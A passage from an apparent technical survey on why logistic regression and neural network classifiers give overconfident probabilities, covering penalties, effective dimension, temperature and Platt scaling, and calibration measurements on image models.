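Averaging over weight vectors is not enough to prevent overconfidence. With the accuracy-tuned penalty, empirical Bayes had almost the same test error as the ridge fit, within about 0.00001, and was also overconfident. The version tuned by evidence was well calibrated even though its prior and likelihood weren't the ones that generated the data. This supports attributing the overconfidence to the fitting method, because this version, unlike the Bayes-optimal predictor, doesn't require knowledge of how the data arise. However, sampling from all plausible weight vectors takes a lot of computation when there are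 many features. Clarté and colleagues avoided this with a message-passing algorithm suited to their model, but the proof that it matches exact empirical Bayes is still incomplete.

A cheaper option is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution of plausible weight vectors with a Gaussian centred on the ridge fit. The variance of this Gaussian is large in directions where the training loss is flat. If V is the resulting variance of an input's score s, the prediction is

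E[σ(s + √V·Z)] ≈ σ( s / √(1 + πV/8) )

The Laplace approximation is always less confident than the ridge fit. In the limit, V is the same for every new input, so the approximation divides all scores by practically the same number. But that number comes from the curvature of the training loss, which is a poor guide to how overconfident the fit is. With tuned penalties, V stayed below about 2, so the scores were divided by at most about 1.34. With almost no penalty, V reached several hundred, and a V of 500 means dividing the scores by 14.

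The correction therefore helped fits that were very overconfident and harmed the loss-tuned fit, which had been close to calibrated. With 10 samples per input and no extra noise, it made even the nearly unpenalised fit underconfident once there were enough features. With 20 samples per input and much more predictable labels, it did so for all three penalties.

Clarté and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and calibration. In their main setting, the penalty with the lowest test error gave overconfident probabilities, and the better-calibrated fits misclassified slightly more inputs. I think "fundamental" is too strong, because the trade-off arises from using one penalty to control both the direction and the length of the weights, when accuracy depends only on the direction. Berta and colleagues also found that when the features range evenly from informative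 to uninformative, the best penalty for calibration can be stronger or weaker than the one that best separates the classes, depending on the ratio of features to samples and the difficulty of the problem.

### Why weak directions count for some methods and not others

If we convert a feature from metres to kilometres, its values become 1,000 times smaller, the MLE makes its weight 1,000 times larger, and every prediction stays the same. As in Zhao and colleagues' argument for correlated features, the same holds for any invertible linear transformation of the features. A direction in which the samples barely vary therefore counts as much as any other, and for a given signal strength only the raw number of features matters.

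A ridge penalty breaks this symmetry. It penalizes the larger weight that the feature in kilometres needs, so the fit uses that feature less. Consider uncorrelated features with variances s₁, s₂ and so on. If we rescale them all to variance 1, a penalty of μ on the original weights becomes a penalty of μ/sᵢ on the rescaled ones, so features with lower variance get a stronger penalty.

The effective dimension turns this into a number. *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression*, published in 2009, and *Beyond Least-Squares* (2019) define it as

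tr( H (H + μI)⁻¹ )

where H is the curvature matrix of the expected loss at the true weights. If c is the average slope of the logistic function at the true scores, H is roughly c times the feature covariance, and the effective dimension is roughly

Σᵢ sᵢ / (sᵢ + η), where η = μ/c

A feature adds almost 1 to the sum if its variance is far above η and almost nothing if its variance is far below η. It is at most d, which the sum reaches when there is no penalty. The sum divided by n corresponds to the average leverage, the share of a sample's fitted score that its own label determines. *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (2009) finds that the excess loss of a ridge fit behaves like a closely related effective dimension divided by n, plus a bias term for the signal that the penalty removes.

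Here is the effective dimension of 2,000 features for a flat spectrum, where every variance is 1, and for a decaying one, where feature i has variance i⁻²:

| η | Flat spectrum | Decaying spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,998 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 1,980 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 1,818 | 4.5 |

An η of about 40 would also bring the flat spectrum down to 49, but it would shrink every direction, including those that carry the signal, by a factor of about 41. With the decaying spectrum, an η of 0.001 shrinks the tenth feature by only 9%.

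The random-features model also has weak directions. For n = 2d, Clarté and colleagues plotted results for up to eight times as many random features as inputs. At that maximum, the linear copies of the inputs span only d of the 8d directions. Those d directions have an average variance of about 3.4, compared with 0.04 for the other 7d, so most of the added weights belong to weak directions. These weights count fully in an unpenalised fit, which therefore reaches the separability threshold sooner. A penalty greatly reduces their effect.

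### Thousands of features at little cost

Nakakita (2024), in *Dimension-free uniform concentration bound for logistic regression*, studied logistic regression with a cap on the length of the weight vector. The bound depends on the effective rank, which is the sum of the feature variances divided by the largest variance in any direction. If the effective rank divided by the sample size n goes to zero while the cap and the largest variance stay bounded, the training loss approaches the expected loss on new data for all allowed weight vectors at once. The number of features does not appear in the bound, and the labels needn't follow a logistic model.

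To illustrate this, Nakakita simulated 3,000 features and 1,000 samples with almost noiseless labels, and capped the length of the weights at 1:

| Feature variances | Effective rank | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 3,000 | 100% | 64.5% |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 8.6 | 74.7% | 71.3% |

Both training sets are separable, since there are more features than samples. But with decaying variances, separating the data would require large weights on weak features, which the cap rules out. The fit concentrated on the strong features instead. Its weights had the correct sign for 93% of the ten strongest features but only 60% of all 3,000.

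Nakakita measured accuracy, not calibration, but we can work out the average confidence from the cap. With equal variances, the fitted weights had length exactly 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the average confidence is 67.5%, 3 points above the test accuracy. With decaying variances, the average confidence is at most 67.5%, below the accuracy of 71.3%, so that fit is underconfident. A low effective rank thus protects against fitting noise, but the probabilities can still be wrong if the cap is set at the wrong value.

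The second of Wu and colleagues' bounds for early stopping shows the same dependence on the spectrum. Apart from constants, its main terms are

k/n + √((sₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₂ + …)/n)

with k chosen to make the sum smallest. We can think of k as the number of directions that the fit learns individually, while the square root is the price of all the others together.

With a flat spectrum and fewer features than samples, the best choice is k = d, because leaving out even one direction of variance 1 costs √(1/n), while learning it costs only 1/n. The bound is then d/n, the same ratio as in the law for the unpenalised fit. If the variances fall like i^(−a) with a above 1, the sum of those after the k-th is of order k^(1−a). Setting the two terms equal gives

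k = n^(1/(1+a)), and a bound of order n^(−a/(1+a))

For a = 2 and 1,000 samples, k is about 10, whether there are 2,000 features or two million. With a million samples, k is only about 100. The bound also limits the probability error.

This works only if the signal lies mostly in the strong directions. Suppose direction i contributes i^(−b) to the variance of the true score. The bound requires w⋆ to have finite length, so b must be greater than a + 1. Otherwise only Wu and colleagues' slower bound applies. For a = b = 2, that bound shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many samples. Penalties and early stopping tend to suppress signals such as a disease marker that varies little between patients but strongly affects their risk.

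These are upper bounds, and Wu and colleagues note that they don't capture the exact trade-off between fitting noise and missing signal. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) comes closer for classification error, but doesn't cover the accuracy of the probabilities. Its bound uses the same effective dimension, Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + η), and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor when the variances decay quickly.

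### Which ratio to use

The appropriate ratio therefore depends on how the model is fitted:

| Method | Ratio that matters for calibration |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, data not separable | Fitted weights per sample |
| Ridge penalty | Effective dimension per sample, at the chosen penalty |
| Early stopping | Roughly the same, with μ = 1/(step size × number of steps) |
| Training to the end on separable data | None, since the gap at level p always tends to p − ½ |
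| Bayes-optimal prediction | None, since the gap is zero |

For ridge and early stopping, the ratio of effective dimension to samples indicates how much noise the model fits. It doesn't determine the calibration gap, because a very strong penalty lowers the effective dimension but makes the model underconfident.

The table doesn't include the number of input dimensions, but that number still matters indirectly. If the signal is spread over many equally strong inputs, no penalty can lower the effective dimension without losing signal, and every method gets the direction of the weights wrong. This error limits how informative the predictions can be, though they can still be calibrated.

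Over-parameterisation, meaning more weights than samples, is neither necessary nor sufficient for overconfidence. With unpenalised maximum likelihood, adding weights makes predictions more overconfident, but overconfidence reaches its maximum once the data become separable, at half a weight per sample or less. Evidence-tuned empirical Bayes stayed close to calibrated with four times as many weights as samples.

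## Whether rescaling the scores on held-out data repairs the probabilities

Multiplying every score by the same number can also improve a model's calibration without refitting. One chooses the number using labelled samples held out from the fit. In the earlier example with κ = 0.2 and γ² = 5, the best multiplier for the MLE is about 0.38. After rescaling, events predicted at 90% happen about 90% of the time, compared with 69% before. Events with rescaled predictions of 60% and 99% happen 59.8% and 99.4% of the time.

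A multiplier changes only the length of the fitted weights, so if it restores calibration, the probabilities were wrong on average because the weights were too long for their direction. The direction can still be wrong. In this example the weights remain 32 degrees from the true direction, and the multiplier compensates by shortening them to about 1.5, well below the true length of 2.24. No multiplier can change the model's error rate on new inputs, which is about 27%, compared with 20.5% for the true weights.

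### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides every score by a positive number T, the temperature. It works like this:

1. Compute the fitted scores of the held-out samples.
2. Find the multiplier β = 1/T that gives these samples the lowest average log loss.
3. Multiply the scores of all new inputs by β.

Guo and colleagues popularized the method for neural networks in 2017. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces it to the statistician David Cox, who used the multiplier in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. Cox took a multiplier between 0 and 1 to mean that the "probabilities vary too much".

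The loss is a convex function of β, so a simple search finds the minimum. There the derivative is zero:

Σᵢ (σ(βsᵢ) − yᵢ) sᵢ = 0

The MLE satisfies the same equation on its training data with β = 1. Minimising the same loss again on held-out data helps because the second fit estimates a single number from fresh labels, whereas the first estimates d weights, which adapt to the noise in the training labels.

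The method fails if the model classifies every held-out sample correctly, which can easily happen when the held-out set is small. The loss then keeps falling as the scaling factor β grows, just as it does for separable training data, and the rescaled model becomes more overconfident than the original. Mattei and Loureiro suggest capping β at 1 or adding a little regularisation.

Small held-out sets also make the estimate of β imprecise. In the example above, its relative standard error is about 2.2/√m under textbook theory, where m is the number of held-out samples. That is 22% for 100 samples and 7% for 1,000. If the estimate is 22% too large, predictions of 90% come true 86% of the time, and if it is 22% too small, they come true 95% of the time. Rescaling with even 100 held-out samples therefore usually removes most of the original 21-point gap.

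Platt scaling adds a shift, so the new prediction is σ(As + B). This is a logistic regression with the fitted score as its only feature, and A is the calibration slope that medical statisticians use. Berta and colleagues note that the shift is necessary when the classes are unbalanced or the data are not centred. But the shift moves the decision boundary, so it may change some predicted labels. Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the scores that never changes a predicted label.

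Both methods assume that the true log-odds are a linear function of the score. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) points out that when the scores within each class are Gaussian, this assumption holds only if the two classes have the same variance. Otherwise the log-odds also include a quadratic term in the score, which the paper proposes adding.

More flexible methods group the scores into bins and use the frequency of label 1 in each bin. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and found that smooth functions did better than bins. It ranked the methods by how often each beat the others on the Brier score, a proper loss. Estimates of calibration error depend on the choice of bins and can miss the harm done when a method discards useful information.

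### Expectation consistency

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, proposed instead to choose the temperature T at which the model's average confidence on the held-out data equals its accuracy on that data. Raising T lowers the confidence of every prediction, so there is only one such T.

The idea comes from the Bayes-optimal predictor, whose average confidence equals its expected accuracy. Physicists call this equality the Nishimori condition. It is weaker than calibration, because a model can satisfy it while being overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

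The two methods were compared by calculating the proportional limit for ridge-penalised logistic regression on Gaussian features. The labels followed one of three curves: the logistic function, a ramp that rises linearly from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side, or a staircase with steps at 0, one half and 1. With logistic labels, the calibration error of temperature scaling was only about 0.01 percentage points higher than that of the other method.

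The difference was larger for the other two curves. With the staircase and 20 samples per feature, the two temperatures differed by about 30%. In one example, also with 20 samples per feature and almost no penalty, the calibration error was 2.1% before rescaling, 1.2% after temperature scaling and 1.0% after expectation consistency. Expectation consistency had the lower calibration error for all three curves, whether the penalty was tiny, tuned for accuracy or tuned for log loss.

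Clarté and colleagues explain this by noting that temperature scaling fits its multiplier by maximum likelihood, assuming logistic labels, so it does worse when the labels follow another curve. The comparison also depends on the measure used. With enough held-out data, temperature scaling gives the lowest log loss that any single multiplier can reach, so expectation consistency can't beat it on log loss.

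The random-features model, in which the number of weights can differ from the number of inputs, is a harder test. With almost no penalty, its calibration gap at the 75% level peaked at 25 percentage points where the data became separable. Clarté and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the gap to around 0.1 points and removed the peak. The peak therefore came from the length of the weight vector, which is all that temperature scaling changes. Empirical Bayes with an evidence-tuned penalty was still slightly better calibrated.

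### Calculating the correction from the angle

If we knew the angle θ between the fitted and true weights, we could correct the probabilities without estimating a multiplier. The formula for the calibration gap already contains the true frequency of label 1 at each fitted score s. Li and Sur use this frequency as the prediction:

**new prediction = E[σ((γ cos θ / R)·s + γ sin θ·Z)]**

The angular predictor mixes the fitted score with random noise Z, adding more noise as the angle between the fitted and true weight vectors grows. At 90 degrees, the score drops out and every input gets the same prediction.

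If the features are Gaussian and this predictor uses the exact angle, it has no calibration gap at any level, for any n and d. Each new prediction is the average true probability among inputs with the same fitted score, so the average true probability among all inputs that receive the prediction p is also p. Li and Sur also proved that the gap goes to zero in the proportional regime with a consistent estimate of the angle.

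The angular predictor also gives probabilities at least as accurate as those from any other function of the score. Its probability error contains no miscalibration, only the grouping loss, which no adjustment of the scores can lower. Li and Sur's result holds for every Bregman divergence, a family of distance measures that includes the probability error and the excess log loss.

The angle depends on the unknown w⋆, but Li and Sur estimate it from the training data with a formula by Pierre Bellec. For the MLE, the formula simplifies to

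cos² θ ≈ 1 − λ² · (average squared residual) / (κR²)

Here λ is how far a sample moves its own score per unit of residual, and one can compute it from the average leverage. The fraction on the right is the share of the squared length that comes from noise. At κ = 0.1 and γ² = 5, λ is 0.96, the average squared residual is 0.121 and R² is 7.94. The noise share is 14%, and the angle is 22 degrees, as in the earlier table.

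Bellec's general formula also covers penalised fits. It uses the leverage hᵢ, training score tᵢ and residual rᵢ of each sample:

- c is the average of σ′(tᵢ)(1 − hᵢ), and λ is the average leverage divided by c.
- Sᵢ = tᵢ − λrᵢ approximates the score that the sample would have had if it had been left out.

With bars for averages over the training samples, X for the matrix of features and Σ for their covariance,

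(R cos θ)² ≈ (c·S̄² + r̄S̄)² / (‖Σ^(−1/2)Xᵀr‖²/n² + 2c·r̄t̄ + c²·S̄² − κ·r̄²)

where S̄² means the average of Sᵢ², r̄S̄ the average of rᵢSᵢ, and so on. This gives only the size of cos θ. For its sign, Li and Sur check whether scores and labels go together in a small held-out set.

They tested the method on ridge-penalised logistic regression with 1,000 samples and 2,000 correlated Gaussian features, so κ = 2. The labels were logistic, with a signal strength of 3 and an intercept of 1. The estimate of R cos θ was 0.4356, close to the true value of 0.4526. The original fit was poorly calibrated, but the angular predictor was well calibrated. Platt scaling failed with 100 held-out samples but worked with 20,000. The same 100 samples were enough to get the sign of cos θ right in more than 99% of 5,000 trials.

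This comparison favours the angular predictor, because Li and Sur gave it the true link function, including the signal strength and the intercept, while Platt scaling had to estimate the equivalent information from the held-out labels. In practice, one would have to estimate γ as well as the angle.

With enough held-out data, the two methods can agree. Suppose label 1 has probability Φ(a·u + b), where u is the true score scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and Platt scaling uses this same curve with As + B in place of u. Li and Sur proved that as the held-out set grows, Platt scaling converges to the angular predictor, with

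A = cos θ / (R √(1 + a² sin² θ))

B = (b/a) · (1/√(1 + a² sin² θ) − 1)

This follows from the earlier rule for averaging probit curves. When there is an intercept, B isn't zero, because hidden variation moves the intercept towards zero too. The result is only approximate for logistic labels. In the experiment, Platt scaling gave A = 0.340 and B = −0.152, compared with 0.299 and −0.160 from the formulas.

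Li and Sur repeated the experiment with features built from random signs and from uniformly distributed numbers, using both the logistic curve and a clipped straight line, and got similar results. This makes sense because the fitted and true scores are sums over many features, so they are close to jointly Gaussian even when the features are not, as long as a few features don't dominate the sums. The estimate of the angle is less robust, and they found it too unstable to use on features from real datasets.

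### What stays wrong after rescaling

In the example with κ = 0.2, inputs with a rescaled prediction of 90% have true scores with a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 1.2. One in ten has a true probability below 77%, and another one in ten above 98.6%. These inputs all have the same fitted score, so any function of that score gives them all the same probability.

Overconfidence can depend on the length of the feature vector, which is easy to measure. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Beyond Confidence* for unpenalised logistic regression with independent Gaussian features and a weak signal. If new inputs are sorted by length, from shortest to longest, and split into equal-sized groups, the average overconfidence of predictions above one half rises from each group to the next.

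The formula for the calibration gap shows why. An input c times as long as usual has c times as much hidden variation, so the true frequency at a given prediction is closer to one half. Longer inputs also tend to get more extreme predictions.

With many independent Gaussian features, this effect is tiny because all inputs have nearly the same length. With 800 features, about 95% of inputs have lengths within 5% of the average, and this variation changes how often predictions of 90% come true by less than half a percentage point. The effect matters more when some inputs are much longer than others. If we rescale the fit in the example so that it is calibrated for inputs of typical length, predictions of 90% come true about 82% of the time for inputs twice as long and 93% for inputs half as long.

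A single temperature can't correct both groups. By the approximation used earlier for the calibrating length, the right multiplier for an input c times the usual length is about

γ cos θ / (R √(1 + (π/8) c² γ² sin² θ))

so longer inputs need a higher temperature. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted a separate temperature to each group in their experiments, where they grouped inputs by how unusual they were compared with the training data. They propose a multiplier that is a quadratic function of this unusualness, plus a shift for each class. The method needs only three parameters more than there are classes.

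### How much of the loss rescaling can remove

The log loss on new data is the sum of a calibration part, which the best adjustment of the predictions would remove, and a refinement part, which would remain. Writing C for the true frequency of label 1 among inputs with the same prediction p̂,

expected log loss = E[KL(C, p̂)] + E[H(C)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting p̂ when the true frequency is C. H(C) is the entropy, the loss that remains when the prediction is C. Berta and colleagues estimate the refinement part by recalibrating the model and measuring its loss again.

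Here is the split for γ² = 5, calculated from the limits of R and θ. The true weights have a loss of 0.435, and predicting 50% for every input has a loss of 0.693.

| κ | Penalty μ | Log loss | Log loss after the best rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.507 | 0.481 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.679 | 0.525 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.556 | 0.520 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.539 | 0.519 |

At κ = 0.2, the unpenalised fit is barely better than the constant prediction, and rescaling removes 63% of its excess loss over the true weights. At κ = 0.1, it removes only 36%. The share keeps falling at lower ratios because the loss from miscalibration is proportional to the square of the calibration gap, and so to κ², while the loss from error in the direction of the weights is proportional to κ. When data are plentiful, rescaling therefore removes almost none of the loss due to estimation error.

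### Tuning for refinement first

Since rescaling can correct the length afterwards, Berta and colleagues argue that people should choose the penalty or stopping time for refinement alone. In practice, this means the following:

1. Fit the model with each candidate penalty, or save it after each round of training.
2. Apply temperature scaling to each version on the validation data and record the loss after scaling.
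3. Keep the version with the lowest recorded loss, together with its temperature.

In the table, this procedure does almost no better than choosing the penalty with the lowest ordinary loss, since a penalty of 0.04 is close to the best choice for both. The features there all have equal variance, and the best penalties for length and direction are nearly the same.

The best penalties for calibration and refinement are further apart in the two-class Gaussian model behind the gains mentioned earlier. Those gains were 2% of the log loss in Berta and colleagues' main example and up to 25% elsewhere, and were largest where the two penalties were furthest apart. In the main example, logistic regressions on 2,000 samples, repeated 50 times, closely matched the calculated calibration and refinement errors.

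Results on the random-features model also support tuning for refinement first. After temperature scaling, Clarté and colleagues found nearly the same calibration gap whether they had tuned the penalty for accuracy or for loss. But among inputs with a prediction of 75%, the Bayes-optimal probabilities varied less with the accuracy-tuned penalty. That fit also had the lower test error, so they recommend tuning for accuracy and then rescaling. Even so, the variance was roughly 0.01, so an input's Bayes-optimal probability typically differed from the prediction by about 10 percentage points.

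Accuracy is a coarser guide than the loss after rescaling, because it depends only on which side of the decision boundary each input falls on. However, the loss after rescaling uses the validation data both to fit the temperature and to compare the candidates, and Berta and colleagues warn that it can be more prone to overfitting than the ordinary loss when the validation set is small. They suggest cross-validation or a regularised form of recalibration in that case.

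## Whether the results hold for real data and neural networks

The exact formulas in the earlier sections assume Gaussian features and a linear model. Real features may take only a few values or have heavy tails, and a neural network learns its own features. The Gaussian assumption makes the fitted length R and the angle θ converge to known constants. It also makes the fitted and true scores of a new input jointly Gaussian, which the formula for the calibration gap requires.

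### Features that take three values

Sur and Candès tested their theory on simulated genetic data. Each feature is the number of copies of a genetic variant that a person carries, which is 0, 1 or 2. They generated 800 independent features for 4,000 samples, with variant frequencies between 25% and 75%, and rescaled each feature to the same variance. The labels came from a logistic model with γ² = 5, as before.

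The fitted coefficients scattered around 1.499 times the true ones, the same factor as for Gaussian features. In a second test, with 400 features and 500,000 repetitions, the fitted coefficient of a feature with no true effect closely followed the predicted normal distribution. These simulations did not measure calibration, but the calibration gap should be nearly the same as in the Gaussian case, because R and θ follow from the inflation and the noise, and each score is a sum over hundreds of features.

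Rare variants would be a harder test of the theory. If a variant has a frequency of 0.1%, rescaling its feature to variance 1 gives carriers a value of about 22, which a Gaussian feature would almost never reach. Sur and Candès expect their results to hold only for features with "sufficiently light tails". Zhao and colleagues report excellent agreement between the theory and experiments on real data.

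### When the Gaussian formulas carry over

Mathematicians call a result universal if replacing the Gaussian features with others that have the same means and covariances doesn't change it. The usual reason is that scores that sum over many features are nearly Gaussian, by the central limit theorem.

Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, distinguish three meanings of "Gaussian universality". It can mean that a fit performs the same as it would with Gaussian features, that its scores on new inputs are Gaussian, or that its weights are Gaussian. With squared loss, performance can match the Gaussian case even when the scores are not Gaussian. They demonstrated this with 30 two-peaked features and 50 samples, and the match failed once they mixed absolute error into the loss.

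Logistic regression doesn't have this protection. Existing proofs for losses like the logistic loss assume that the scores are close to Gaussian in every direction the fitted weights might take. *Universality of High-Dimensional Logistic Regression and a Novel CGMT under Dependence* (2025) extends this approach to dependent training samples, such as altered copies of the same image. Yaakoubi and colleagues object that the fitted weights can align with a direction in the data where the assumption fails.

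For penalised fits, they derive a more general description, in which the fitted score is a weighted sum of the features, using the average fitted weights, plus independent Gaussian noise. The score is Gaussian only if the weighted sum is. Part of the derivation rests on a conjecture, so it is not yet a full proof.

Bai and colleagues' theorem, which says that a fit is overconfident at every level above one half, depends on the distribution of the features. Suppose that one yes-or-no feature determines whether a patient's risk is 10% or 90%, and hundreds of other features are useless. With plenty of data, estimation error spreads the predictions for the high-risk patients slightly, say between 85% and 94%. But 90% of these patients are ill whatever their prediction, so the model is underconfident at 85% and overconfident at 94%.

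### Elliptical and heavy-tailed features

Elliptical features are Gaussian features multiplied by a random factor c that is shared by all the features of an input. They model data in which some inputs are extreme in every respect. The derivation of the calibration gap still works for them, with one change. Among inputs with fitted score s, the true score is

(γ cos θ / R)·s + c γ sin θ·Z

The multiplier is the same for every input, but hidden variation grows with c. Hidden variation always moves the true frequency towards one half, so any fit with a wrong direction and R ≥ γ cos θ is overconfident at every level. For elliptical features, the gap therefore has the same sign as in the Gaussian case if the weights are not too short, but its size can differ.

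R and θ can differ too. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) derives the performance of ridge-penalised classifiers, including logistic regression, and shows that it depends on the features' tails even when their means and covariances match. The Gaussian formulas therefore fail for heavy-tailed features. In *The Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Tang and Ye (2020) proved that a sharp threshold for separability also exists for many elliptical distributions, but they warn that their formula for it may fail for others, such as log-normal ones.

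### Logistic regression on images

Bai and colleagues also tested logistic regression on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. They used the first five classes, with 25,000 training images and 5,000 test images. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so κ is about 0.12. With several classes, the model fits one weight vector per class, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts.

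The fit was overconfident on the test images, most clearly at high confidence. On its own, this result could be due to estimation error in the weights or to the choice of model, since the true class probabilities for photographs almost certainly don't follow a logistic model of the pixels.

To test for overconfidence without misspecification, Bai and colleagues took the logistic model fitted to the true labels, drew a random new label for every image from its predicted probabilities, and fitted a second model to the new labels. The new labels come from a logistic model, so misspecification can't cause any overconfidence that remains. The images are still real photographs, so the test also drops the assumption that the features are Gaussian.

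The second model was more overconfident than the first, so misspecification is not necessary for overconfidence on real images. The comparison doesn't show that misspecification reduces overconfidence, because the new labels may also be more or less predictable than the true ones. In a rerun with all ten classes, where the classifier was right only 40% of the time, predictions were overconfident for both kinds of label.

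This is good evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size, since Bai and colleagues had no theoretical curve for five classes and real pixels to compare with. They also trained for a fixed 90 passes through the data. The training loss had levelled off by then, but neighbouring pixels are so similar that many directions in the data have very low variance. Gradient descent learns the weights in those directions slowly, so the fit may have had some of the benefit of early stopping.

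### Measurements on neural networks

For neural networks, the connection to the linear theory is an analogy. No theorem described so far covers a network that learns its features.

The analogy looked strong in 2017. Guo and colleagues measured calibration errors of 15% or more for two large image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. One of them is the network with a mean confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. Several of their findings resemble results for logistic regression:

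- Temperature scaling removed most of the error. A separate multiplier for each class gave nearly the same solution as a single one, as if the scores were simply too large.
- Calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay, a form of ridge penalty, well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy.
- Late in training, the test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the test images rose.

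Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image models and found that some of the newest and most accurate were among the best calibrated. Miscalibration had not grown with model size overall, although the earlier finding that deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated suggested that it would. Within most families, larger models did have somewhat higher calibration errors, but the differences between families were more important.

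The amount of data used for pretraining, an initial stage of training on a large general dataset, made little difference to calibration. For one model, the calibration error after temperature scaling stayed at about 1.8% when the pretraining set grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images. Judging only by the number of parameters per training image, one would have expected a large improvement.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that some later models err in the opposite direction. ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, three more recent image models, were underconfident on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. The following table compares calibration errors from the two studies, which used slightly different bins:

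| Model | Dataset | Calibration error | After temperature scaling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet 5 | CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% | Guo and colleagues |
| ResNet 110 | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | Guo and colleagues |
| ResNet 152 | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% | Guo and colleagues |
| Vision Transformer | ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% | Hekler and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt (underconfident) | ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% | Hekler and colleagues |

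The newer models were trained with extensive pretraining and strong regularisation. In logistic regression, too strong a penalty also makes predictions underconfident, so the fourth explanation, that overconfidence comes from fitting without restraint, can naturally account for the reversal to underconfidence. However, Hekler and colleagues compared finished models, so they can't tell which part of the training caused it.

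Underconfidence can help when the inputs change. On a newly collected version of ImageNet, all the models became more confident relative to their accuracy. This raised the calibration error of the older models by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points and lowered that of the newer ones, which had been underconfident, by 2.2 to 3.7. A temperature chosen on the original images can then make calibration worse, and on heavily corrupted images it raised EVA's calibration error by up to 3.4 points.

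### Learned features

The last layer of an image classifier is a logistic regression whose features are the outputs of the previous layer. It often has only a few hundred features and tens of thousands of training images, so κ is around 0.01. If the features were fixed in advance and there were two classes, the first-order formula for γ = 1 would give a calibration gap of at most about 1.4 percentage points. Guo and colleagues measured a calibration error of 4.6% for ResNet 110 on CIFAR-10 and far more on CIFAR-100. The comparison is rough because these datasets have more classes, but the last layer alone is unlikely to account for errors of this size.

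The linear theory leaves out the labels' effect on the features. Training moves the features of the training images so that the classes separate, and the features of new images don't separate as cleanly. In logistic regression, a sample's label determines on average a fraction κ of its own fitted score. In a network that can memorise its training labels, each label can influence its own score much more than the last layer's κ suggests. Computing κ from all the weights instead doesn't help, because many networks have far more weights than training images. κ would then be above the separability threshold for all of these networks, including the well-calibrated ones.

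The random-features model described earlier only partly resembles a real neural network, because training never changes its hidden layer. The loss of a real network also has many minima, and which one training reaches depends on the optimiser as well as the data.

### Calibration, curvature and margins

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, measured calibration throughout training, not only at the end. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and tracked its sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction. Sharpness and calibration error on the training images rose together, peaked at about the same time and fell together. The correlation between the two was between 0.63 and 0.92, depending on the optimiser.

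The explanation uses the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. With two classes, this is the signed score from the section on separable data. Let Q be the average of e^(−margin) over a set of images. For K classes, Morosini and colleagues proved that

calibration error ≤ (K − 1)·Q

and that sharpness is at most a constant times Q, if the scores don't react too strongly to changes in the weights. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the calibration error on those images is also at least Q/K, so the two quantities go to zero together.

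The same thing happens in ordinary logistic regression. Each sample contributes to the curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), which is small when the prediction is confident. If the model classifies every training sample correctly, its training calibration error is the average gap between its confidence and 100%. Scaling up the weights then reduces both the curvature and the calibration error, because it makes the predictions more confident.

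Calibration on the training data is therefore a poor guide to calibration on new inputs, since longer weights improve the former while making the model overconfident on new inputs. Morosini and colleagues saw this with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of its updates across directions. Its training calibration error fell close to zero while its test calibration error stayed high. On test images, sharpness and calibration error were strongly correlated for three of the five optimisers, but not for Muon or AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam.

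The first bound applies to new images, but it is often too loose to be useful. Every misclassified image has a negative margin and contributes more than 1 to the average, so Q exceeds the error rate. With ten classes, the bound is above 100% whenever the network misclassifies more than one image in nine.

They then changed the training loss to encourage margins that survive small changes to the image. In a larger network, ResNet-20, this gave the following results on the CIFAR-10 test images:

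| Optimiser | Accuracy, ordinary loss | Calibration error, ordinary loss | Accuracy, new loss | Calibration error, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 75.2% | 8.1% | 80.1% | 5.6% |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 6.1% | 83.2% | 4.5% |
| Muon | 80.3% | 6.5% | 81.7% | 1.9% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 85.0% | 2.0% | 85.2% | 1.7% |

The last optimiser looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. With the ordinary loss, its calibration error was less than a third of Muon's on the same network and data. The ratio of weights to training images is identical in every row, so it can't explain the differences. But these networks are small, and Morosini and colleagues leave the extension to language models for future work.

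### Linear classifiers on a language model's activations

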